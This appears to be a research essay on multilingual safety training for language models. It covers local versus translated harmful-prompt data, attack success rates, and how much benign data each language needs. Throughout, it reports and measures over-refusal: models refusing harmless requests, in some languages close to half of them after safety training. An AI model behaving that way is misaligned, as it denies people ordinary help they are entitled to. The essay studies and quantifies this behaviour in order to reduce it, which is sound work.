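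The team trained Aya 23 8B on mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. On English prompts translated into the other languages, the 15% mixture reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 31.3% to 13.6% with SFT and to 14.2% with SFT followed by DPO. DPO without SFT reduced it only to 22.4%. The team judged SFT followed by DPO the best compromise because GPT-4 preferred that model's answers to the original model's on 71% of ordinary prompts, compared with 67% after SFT alone.

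They then kept the 15% mixture and changed the kind of harm in its safety part. Working backwards from the reductions they report, the original model had an ASR of 26.3% on local prompts and 36.1% on global ones. After training, the figures were:

| Safety examples | Local prompts, SFT | Local prompts, SFT then DPO | Global prompts, SFT | Global prompts, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
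| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

With DPO, training only on local harms gave the lowest ASR on both local-harm and global-harm prompts, even compared with training on global harms.

Aakanksha and colleagues don't state how many examples each arm had, but a larger quantity of data can't explain the local-only arm's lead. They give a larger volume of safety examples as one reason the combined arm did slightly better than the global-only arm on local prompts, which suggests that the combined arm was bigger. They also write that the training data contained more global harms than local ones. Since the seeds were evenly split, the rephrasing step must have produced more global prompts. If so, the local-only arm was the smallest of the three and still led. If the arms were equal in size, the comparison isolates the kind of harm.

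The calculation that gives a transfer coefficient between languages also works between kinds of harm. If we assume equal arms and exponential returns, one local example reduced global harms about as much as 1.4 global examples after DPO, and one global example reduced local harms about as much as 0.7 local examples. After SFT alone, the figures were 1.1 and 0.95, so the two kinds of example were nearly interchangeable. These estimates attribute all of the improvement to the safety data, although the general data may have contributed some of it.

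Almost all of the local advantage appeared in the DPO step. DPO lowered the local-only model's ASR by about three points on both kinds of prompt, but changed the other two models' ASR by less than one point. The model trained on both local and global examples did about as well as the global-only model on local prompts and slightly worse on global ones. This is also hard to explain, because if local examples were simply more effective, the combined model should have scored between the other two.

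Chance in training could account for this, because the team reports only one result per arm, but the choice of test prompts probably can't. With the seeds removed, the six languages together have about 1,500 local prompts, so the margin of error is about 1.5 points at an ASR of 10%. The three-point gaps after DPO exceed that margin, but the gaps between arms on local prompts after SFT don't.

### The judge, the seeds and the French exception

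In this experiment, GPT-4 both chose the preferred answers for training and judged the trained models, so any harm it overlooks would affect both the training data and the evaluation. Human raters found roughly twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did, but they rated only the main models, not the three arms, and the published ratings combine local and global prompts.

This matters most for local harms. The original model had a lower ASR on local prompts than on global ones, which might mean that it handled them better or that GPT-4 missed more of the harm. Aakanksha and colleagues raise the second possibility. They conclude that local harms are slightly harder to reduce, because the combined DPO run cut ASR by 59.7% on local prompts and 64.2% on global ones. Local ASR still ended lower (10.6% against 12.9%) because it started lower.

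Another possible explanation for the success of local data is that the 300 local seeds covered more distinct situations than the 300 global ones. Six groups of writers working independently will often come up with the same global harms, such as bombs and suicide. A Hindi prompt about threatening Dalits (a group at the bottom of the caste system) and an Arabic request for insults to use on a Lebanese person have less in common. If variety explains the success, a developer could get the same benefit from a more varied set of global seeds, which would cost much less than hiring native writers.

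Training reduced ASR by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, and ASR rose on French local prompts. The team has no explanation and calls for more research. Only about 310 French local prompts remained for testing, so a rise of a few points could be chance. Debatable prompts could also contribute. For example, a model that becomes more helpful might give fuller advice on reducing the police budget, which a strict judge might count as harmful.

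### Putting local names into translated requests

Automated localization is cheaper than native writing. Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model write a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organisations, events, public figures and sensitive topics. A second model checked the cards. The pipeline then took a translated template, such as one about recruiting for an extremist group, and looked for an entity on the card to fill its slot. A judge model rejected poor fits, and only about 27% of the HarmBench templates could be filled with a local entity.

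Overall, the localized prompts were not stronger attacks than ordinary translations. Of seven leading models tested on HarmBench, five had a significantly lower ASR on the localized prompts, and only Apertus 8B had a significantly higher one (12.4%, versus 10.1% on the translations). For Apertus 70B, the ASR was 5.9% versus 13.1%. These averages probably aren't directly comparable, because the translated figures appear to cover every template, while the localized ones cover only those where a local name made sense.

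A smaller test dealt with this problem by using only requests that had both versions, in 12 languages and on two models. It also included a version that inserted the local entity without otherwise rewording the prompt.

| Prompt | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic entity, translated template | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local entity, reworded around it | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Local entity, wording unchanged | 13.1% | 13.3% |

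The failure rates were similar, but the failures often occurred on different requests. To measure this, the team used the *Jaccard index*:

$$J = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T \cup L|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of requests that got a harmful answer with a generic entity, and $L$ is the set that did so with a local entity, counting each language separately. The index was 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. At 0.45, if 100 requests fail in at least one version, 45 fail in both and 55 in only one. About 45% of those 55, or 25 requests, failed only in the local version, so a developer who tested only generic translations would miss about a quarter of the failures.

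However, this doesn't show that the local names caused the difference. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that a template often gets a harmful answer with one entity and a refusal with another, even when both are generic. Scoring only one filled version per template missed roughly half of the templates that could break the model. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to each vulnerable request half the time, whatever the entity. Two independent attempts would then both get harmful answers on a quarter of those requests, and exactly one would on half of them, for an index of 0.33. An index of 0.40 is therefore possible without any cultural effect. Measuring the overlap between two sets of generic prompts would show how much of the difference could be due to local names.

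The prompts are also local only in a limited sense, because a model chose the names and each underlying request came from an English seed. Speakers of 11 languages rated the prompts' cultural fit at 4.46 out of 5, but none of the prompts could cover a harm the English writers hadn't thought of, such as the one about the Badjao.

Joshi and colleagues came closer to testing whether localization helps in training. For their safety classifier, a language model sorted English examples into generic ones, such as how to rob a house, and culturally specific ones. Another model rewrote only the culturally specific examples for each target country, so that a request for jokes about Jews became one for jokes about Sardars (Sikhs) in the Indian version. Google Translate then translated both sets.

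The adaptation raised the average F1 over eight test columns to 82.8, from 81.7 for a classifier trained on plain translations. Nearly half of the gain came from the PolyGuardPrompts prompts (74.9 to 78.9), and the next largest gain was on XSafety (59.9 to 62.9), which consists of translated queries. The score rose only 1.1 points on the handwritten Aya Red-teaming prompts and fell 0.5 points on RTP-LX, a test of toxic text that includes culturally specific content. The adaptation may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied.

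The filter also excluded local harms that appear only after adaptation. The pipeline kept an adapted example only if a jury of models gave it the same label as its English original. The Persian "monkey" prompt could not pass because it is offensive, while its English original is harmless.

### What local datasets have changed

The clearest example of a training set with a large local share comes from Indonesia. For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote 321 prompts by hand on subjects such as ethnic stereotypes, disputed history, religion and the supernatural. A language model expanded these to 1,042, and native speakers checked the results. The team also added translated English prompts that they had adapted to Indonesia, for instance by replacing the name DeShawn with Slamet and the US social security number with the Indonesian identity number.

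The training set had 2,014 examples, all in formal Indonesian, and by subtraction about 46% of them were specific to Indonesia. The team fine-tuned Sailor2 8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages that had the highest rate of unsafe answers among the ten they tested. They tested the fine-tuned model on 500 prompts in each of four language varieties, including 123 specific to Indonesia.

| Test language | Unsafe answers, all prompts, before | After | Unsafe answers, Indonesia-specific prompts, before | After |
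|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% | 7.0% | 46% | 9% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% | 5.8% | 43% | 4% |
| Javanese | 39.2% | 9.0% | 49% | 12% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% | 9.0% | 44% | 12% |

Safety training in formal Indonesian also reduced unsafe answers in Javanese and Sundanese, which have far less digital text. Safety improved about as much on local harms as on the rest. Misinformation was the hardest category to improve, with unsafe answers in formal Indonesian falling only from 33 to 15 out of 54.

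The team didn't train a comparison model on only the translated prompts, so the handwritten prompts may not have been necessary. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the team didn't check whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions about religion or ethnic groups.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar resource for ten African languages. For each one, a language model generated about 500 situations set in a country where people speak that language, covering matters such as ethnic tension, political grievances and access to healthcare. Three native speakers from that country rated how plausible and authentic the situations were. The model then wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each situation. The team translated the prompts by machine, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each language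 has roughly 950 to 980 training prompts.

Because every prompt exists in both English and an African language, the dataset separates the effect of the language from that of the local content. A judge model scored how well each assistant handled safety and risk, from 0 to 100:

| Model | English version | African-language version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 |
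| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.9 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 |

Llama handled situations from Nigeria or Ethiopia fairly well in English, so its low score in the local languages is mostly a language problem. Many of its failures may not be dangerous, because Azime and colleagues found that weaker models' answers to harmful requests were often too garbled or incomplete to help.

Fine-tuning on this data raised the F1 of Tiny Aya Earth, a small model from Cohere, from 75.5 to 86.8 at telling safe from unsafe prompts in the African languages. For a model already adapted to African languages, the same training mainly helped on the English versions, where F1 rose from 41.8 to 82.0. Here too, no model was trained only on translated global harms, so the value of the local content remains unknown.

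The best evidence against relying on translation comes from Singapore, where many people mix English with other languages in a variety called Singlish. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes LionGuard 2, a content filter that covers harms specific to Singapore and trains on Singlish text. It beat commercial filters across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that adding naively translated training data made it worse. But the review also describes a 2025 study in which translating text into English before classifying its toxicity beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. Translation may therefore hurt a filter more when applied to its training data than when applied to the text it checks.

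*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a Southeast Asian test set in seven languages, also separates the two kinds of harm. One subset covers safety topics common around the world, and the others cover regional content. Native speakers wrote or verified every sample, and each has an English counterpart. A developer could use the set to measure whether a model's local gap is larger than its global one before paying for local training data. The paper criticises RabakBench, a Singaporean set, because its prompts come from online forums and mostly resemble conversations between people rather than requests to a chatbot.

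### Whose definition of harm

Native writers can recognise harms that outsiders miss, but their judgments also reflect local politics. *IndoSafety* treats support for regional separatism as a harm and requires the model to refuse. It also counts as harmful any narrative that misuses Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy, to justify discrimination or violence. Few people would object to the Pancasila rule, but arguing for a region's independence is lawful political speech in many countries. A model trained on the separatism rule might refuse to help an Indonesian speaker in the Netherlands write an essay supporting Papuan independence.

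A developer can usually apply one definition of a global harm in every language. For local harms, the developer has to choose whose rules to adopt, and a model trained on contradictory rules may apply them inconsistently. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) handles this by attaching a written policy to each test dialogue in ten African languages, based on questions that experts contributed. The label records whether the assistant's answer complies with that policy, so the same answer can comply with one policy and violate another. Developers could use the same format in training, which would at least make the chosen rules visible.

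### Dividing the work between translators and native writers

Developers could translate seeds for globally shared harms into every language and have native writers work only on local harms. Or they could ask writers in every language to cover both kinds of harm.

The strongest argument for having native speakers write only local prompts is that English collections already contain thousands of global harms that are cheap to translate, but translation can't add harms that the originals lack. In Aya Red-teaming, two thirds of the handwritten prompts were global, and many of them probably restate ideas from those collections. If the writers had worked only on local harms, the dataset could have had about 930 local prompts per language instead of about 320. Native speakers are also needed to check translations and label answers for calibrating the judge, so each global prompt they write takes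 time from work that is harder to replace.

The ablation by Aakanksha and colleagues gives this plan some support. Local examples worked at least as well as global ones against global harms, so a developer probably won't lose much by having writers spend most of their time on local prompts. But this evidence comes from one model and a judge that misses many harmful answers.

There are good reasons to mix, though. Native speakers phrase even global requests differently from translations, using slang and other scripts. The Hindi writers for Aya Red-teaming, for example, typed their prompts in Latin letters. A model trained only on tidy translations might not recognise those versions. Global harms can also be more severe. A model that helps a Hausa speaker make a poison is more dangerous than one that repeats a stereotype, so a shortage of good global examples in a language could do more harm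 than a shortage of local ones. But local harms can be just as dangerous. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model that recommended toxic local products to Hausa speakers as safe.

Specialising could also teach the model to associate local names with harm. If the Badjao appear in the safety data only in hateful prompts, the model may learn to refuse any question about them. After safety training on Neuwinger and colleagues' data, Apertus 8B gave harmful answers to 0.1% of localized prompts and 1.2% of translated ones. The lower rate on localized prompts could be a real improvement, or the model could be treating local names as a sign of harm. Azime and colleagues avoid the problem by writing harmless and harmful prompts about the same situation. A developer who budgets for harmful local prompts should also budget for harmless ones.

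Having native writers specialise in local harms seems the better default, though they should also write a modest number of global prompts in each language to catch what translation misses. How far they specialise depends on the quality of the translations. In Singlish or Wolof, where machine translation is weak, native writers probably need to cover both kinds of harm. In Spanish or French, they can leave almost all the global harms to translation.

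The expansion steps suggest the local sets don't need to be large. Azmi and colleagues expanded 321 handwritten prompts into 1,042, and Aakanksha and colleagues got about nine training examples from each seed. A few hundred local seeds per community may be enough to start with, if native speakers check the expanded versions.

This part of the budget should also be divided by community rather than by language, because one language can serve many communities. Aakanksha and colleagues' English example of a local harm is about girls in Malaysia. *IndoSafety* covered harms relevant to Javanese and Sundanese speakers with training data in formal Indonesian alone. A developer could therefore hire Javanese and Sundanese writers to write in Indonesian, which the model handles better. For Spanish, the developer would need separate writers in Mexico, Argentina and Spain for local harms, but could use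 one translated set of global harms for all three countries.

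## Benign examples and the loss of usefulness in each language

Harmful examples in a safety mixture teach the model to refuse. If most of the Swahili text in training ends in a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing Swahili in general, which is easier than learning which Swahili requests are dangerous. Harmless Swahili requests with helpful answers remove that shortcut. Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones work best, because then neither the language nor the phrasing predicts whether to refuse.

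RefusEU had no such examples, which may be why balanced training made its 70B model worse at ordinary tasks in Latvian.

Neuwinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of look-alike requests. *Direct* ones are safe to answer in full. *Bounded* ones have a legitimate purpose, but a complete answer would include dangerous detail, so the training answer helps but omits that detail. They measure over-refusal only on direct requests, because refusing a bounded one isn't clearly wrong.

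### How much of each language is refusals

Refusals carry 10.5% of the training weight in the team's SFT data, compared with 73.5% for general instructions. The safety data span 44 languages, but the general data come from the instruction set of the Olmo 3 models and are probably almost all English.

Neuwinger and colleagues don't break down the general data by language, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on those models, lists the data's sources. Only one, a collection called Aya, is labeled "multilingual". It supplies 99,987 prompts, at most 5.4% of the 1,851,189 general rows that Neuwinger and colleagues used. Some non-English text may also come from other sources, such as WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations.

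The table gives the corresponding estimates for a single language, assuming that the safety data are split evenly among the 44 languages and the Aya data evenly among the 43 other than English.

| Share of total training weight | English | Average other language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Benign look-alikes and short requests | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| General instructions | 69.5% | 0.09% |
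| Refusals as a share of that language's weight | 0.3% | 34% |

On these assumptions, about one in 300 English examples is a refusal, compared with one in three in a typical other language. Without the benign examples, the share of refusals in the other language would be nearly three in four.

Developers who choose general data by English test scores have little reason to correct the imbalance. When the Olmo team added Aya data to a base mixture of 100,000 examples, the average over eight English tests went from 29.0 to 29.1. Adding safety data lowered it to 27.0.

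### Over-refusal after each training stage

Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal on direct look-alikes made from the HarmBench requests. The averages cover all 60 test languages.

| Model | English: before | After SFT | After DPO | Average: before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 20.8% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
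| Olmo 3 7B | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

SFT raised the average over-refusal rate across languages in all three models, though it never raised the rate in English. DPO then brought the average below its starting point in Apertus and reversed about 90% of the increase in Llama, but only a third of the increase in Olmo. Testing only in English would have missed Olmo's increase, because its English rate stayed near 10% throughout.

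Olmo's average also hides large differences between languages. After both stages, it refused 45.1% of harmless requests in Swahili, 43.6% in Estonian and 38.9% in Hungarian, up from less than 0.5% in each of these languages. It refused 12.3% in Spanish and 14.6% in German.

Over-refusal also spread to languages with no training examples. Averaged across languages, Olmo's over-refusal rate rose from under 3% to 22% in its 43 non-English training languages, and from under 3% to 14% in the 16 held-out ones. Cross-lingual transfer therefore spreads over-refusal along with the benefit of safety training.

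An experiment on Apertus only partly supports the explanation that the model stayed useful in English because it saw so many ordinary English requests. Neuwinger and colleagues trained the base model with and without the general data. After SFT, over-refusal in English was 9.0% with the general data and 10.1% without it. After DPO, the difference was larger, at 6.5% with it and 15.3% without it. Averaged over languages, over-refusal after DPO was 7.7% with the general data and 12.2% without it. General data seem to help, but benign examples that resemble harmful requests may have been the main factor limiting over-refusal during SFT.

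Olmo may also be bad at telling harmful phrases from harmless ones in languages it knows less well. Wang and colleagues found that models separate the two less clearly outside English. If that is the cause, adding harmless look-alikes in Estonian would help only if the model could learn the distinction from them, and more Estonian pretraining text might help more.

### Are the refusals really mistakes?

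These over-refusal rates probably overstate the problem. The safety experts who rated the prompts' naturalness also checked the labels, and they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" labels. They often thought a softened or fictional version of a request still sounded harmful, so refusing it may be reasonable.

The judge counted partial refusals as well as complete ones. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only complete refusals, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared. A partial refusal is still worse than a helpful answer, but users lose less than they would if every counted refusal were complete.

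How fully Llama seems to recover after DPO also depends on the test. On the look-alikes, it looks almost fully recovered. On OR-Bench, an English set of requests that sound dangerous but are supposed to be harmless, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 35.7% after SFT and was still 24.8% after DPO. But Neuwinger and colleagues' judge found that around 20% of the OR-Bench prompts were harmful. If that is right, a perfect model would refuse about 20%, so 24.8% looks fairly good and the original 4.6% looks too permissive.

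### Losses that refusal rates miss

Models can also become less useful without refusing, by leaving out details or giving vaguer advice. Yoon and colleagues designed a measure called *Safety Cost* to capture both kinds of loss. They give the same harmless but sensitive-sounding request to a safety-trained model and to an unaligned version of it, and a judge model picks the more helpful answer. The Safety Cost in language $L$ is the probability that the unaligned version wins:

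$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L)$$

Ties count as half a win for each side, so 50% means safety training made no difference to helpfulness. A score above 50% means the judge prefers the unaligned model more often than the safety-trained one.

The main experiment tested four large open models and abliterated versions of them on 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal tests, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The table also shows how often each safety-trained model gave unsafe answers to the harmful prompts in MultiJail.

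| Model | Safety Cost, English | Safety Cost, average of five others | Unsafe answers, English | Unsafe answers, average of five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | 7.9% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% |

Gemma and Qwen2.5 lost more usefulness in each of the other five languages than in English. Llama lost about the same amount in every language, and Qwen3 lost the most in English. Non-English users clearly lost more in only two of the four model families, although Yoon and colleagues conclude that they consistently do.

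The losses of usefulness for Gemma and Qwen2.5 are also below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model even outside English. Abliteration may have damaged the version it was compared with. The abliterated Gemma, for instance, scored about 2.5 points lower on ordinary tasks in English. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, if abliteration does similar damage in each language.

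Yoon and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison on 300 ordinary requests unrelated to safety. Gemma's gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to about zero. Most of the extra loss therefore appears only when a request sounds sensitive. Tests of general ability or a handful of ordinary tasks in each language would miss it.

Refusals explained the gaps well on only one of the three tests, the one with requests closest to the line between harmful and harmless. On the other two, the models refused at similar rates across languages, and the loss came mostly from answers with less practical detail or narrower coverage. Answer length explained some of that loss, since Gemma's gap fell to 13.3 points and Qwen2.5's to 8.0 when the team compared only answers of similar length. The judge agreed reasonably well with native speakers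 of English, Korean and Chinese, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 to 0.66.

In a training mixture, the answers to benign examples need to be good as well as compliant. Short, cautious answers in Thai would lower the refusal rate, but they would also teach the model to answer Thai speakers that way.

### English safety data and a misleadingly low cost

Yoon and colleagues also measured Safety Cost without relying on abliteration, using their two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copies' training data differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. The safety data included harmful prompts paired with refusals, as well as examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

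The loss of usefulness was 57.9% in English, while in the other languages it ranged from 39.5% in Thai to 43.8% in Vietnamese. The team left out Korean because both copies wrote garbled Korean. English safety data thus made answers slightly worse in English and somewhat better in the other languages, even though the safety-trained copy had seen fewer non-English instructions. The good answers among the safety examples may have improved the model's writing in general, while making it more cautious mostly in English.

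A cost below 50% in Thai may only mean that the model rarely refuses anything, including harmful requests. Yoon and colleagues attribute the low costs in both Qwen3 experiments to safety behaviour that hardly engaged outside English, though the matched test can't confirm this. Their results for the released Qwen3 32B offer little support for that explanation, since the model gave unsafe answers about as often in the other languages as in English.

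Before the extra safety training, Olmo 3 7B refused 10.3% of harmless requests in English and 2.7% on average across languages. But its attack success rate averaged 21.5% across languages, compared with 1.3% in English. Speakers of other languages got fewer false refusals because the model refused fewer requests of all kinds in those languages, including harmful ones.

### A pair of numbers for every language

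Because one rate can improve at the expense of the other, a developer has to set two numbers in each language, $h_l$ harmful examples and $b_l$ benign ones. The results also need to come in pairs. One way to combine them resembles Youden's index, which medical researchers use to rate diagnostic tests:

$$S_l = 100 - \text{ASR}_l - \text{OR}_l$$

where $\text{OR}_l$ is the over-refusal rate, and both rates are percentages. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything harmfully. On the averages over 60 languages, Apertus went from 79.4 before training to 92.3 after both stages, and Llama from 79.6 to 92.7. Olmo fell from 75.8 to 67.3 after SFT and ended at 77.3, barely better than it started, even though its ASR had fallen from 21.5% to 2.9%.

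This score treats a false refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad. If a false refusal instead counts for more than about 1.1 harmful answers, the training made Olmo worse overall. A developer might well give false refusals less weight, since instructions for a poison do more damage than an unanswered question about pesticides. But people probably ask harmless questions like the one about pesticides much more often.

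Looking at both rates in a single language shows which kind of example to buy next. These results compare the models before training and after SFT and DPO:

| Model and language | ASR | Over-refusal | Most useful next examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, Swahili | 20.3% → 1.0% | 0.3% → 45.1% | Benign |
| Apertus, Yoruba | 26.7% → 1.2% | 0.0% → 27.3% | Benign |
| Apertus, Zulu (held out) | 12.4% → 9.7% | 3.3% → 0.0% | Harmful |
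| Llama, Vietnamese | 5.8% → 1.2% | 14.5% → 1.9% | Neither |

Apertus refused about a quarter of harmless Yoruba requests that resembled harmful ones, although Yoruba was one of its greatest successes by ASR. A developer who looked only at ASR would miss these refusals. The refusal rate may be imprecise because some languages had few usable answers.

The two rates still don't show whether a model understands the request. A model that answers every Yoruba prompt with gibberish would have an ASR of 0%, an over-refusal rate of 0% and a perfect score of 100. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, therefore also counts *deflections*, which are off-target or incoherent answers. On harmless prompts, the models often refused close to half and deflected more in African languages than in English. A complete record for each language would give the shares of prompts that the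 model answered, refused and deflected, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

Recording refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately also helps to diagnose the cause of a safety failure. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured both and found that models often answered harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones, and that their internal activations still distinguished the two kinds of prompt. In such a case the model has understood the request, and the obvious addition is harmful examples with refusals. If the model deflects both kinds of prompt, neither kind of safety example is likely to help much, and the money would be better spent on basic training in the language.

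### How many benign examples

The right ratio of benign to harmful data depends on the training stage. Neuwinger and colleagues gave benign data about 1.5 times the weight of harmful data in SFT. For DPO on Apertus, they used 53,184 benign pairs and 5,088 harmful ones, a ratio of more than 10 to 1.

The second ratio resulted from how many prompts of each kind produced pairs, not from a direct choice by the team. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and a harmful prompt produced a pair only if those answers included both a refusal and an unsafe answer. Most harmful prompts gave no pair because the model never complied. A benign prompt could always supply a rejected answer, because the team instructed the model to refuse when it didn't do so on its own.

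A developer could set the number of pairs for each language by making pairs only from the model's mistakes. Languages with many false refusals would then get many benign pairs, and languages with many harmful answers would get many harmful ones. Each language would need a cap, though, or one with badly translated prompts could take up most of the budget.

Benign look-alikes are also harder to make than harmful prompts. In the training set, Neuwinger and colleagues' pipeline accepted only 52% of its benign candidates, compared with about 99% of its harmful ones. Most of the benign candidates rejected from the HarmBench set were still unsafe. A developer who wants 1,000 benign Hausa examples should therefore plan to generate about 1,900. They should also pay native speakers to check the ones that pass, because the raters often disagreed with the labels.

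Better training methods might reduce the number of benign examples needed. *Who Bridges Safety?* reports that its targeted method kept refusals of harmless requests close to the base model's level.

It is still uncertain how over-refusal in a language responds to the number of benign examples in that language. Aakanksha and colleagues compared safety shares of 0%, 15% and 100% of the whole mixture, and Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison with and without general data also changed every language at once. A direct test would keep the harmful examples fixed and give Swahili, Estonian and Hungarian zero, half, one and two benign look-alikes for each harmful prompt, with ordinary instructions added to keep the total constant. Rotating the ratios among the languages would separate the effect of the ratio from that of the language. Olmo would be a good model to test, since its over-refusal in those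 three languages is high.
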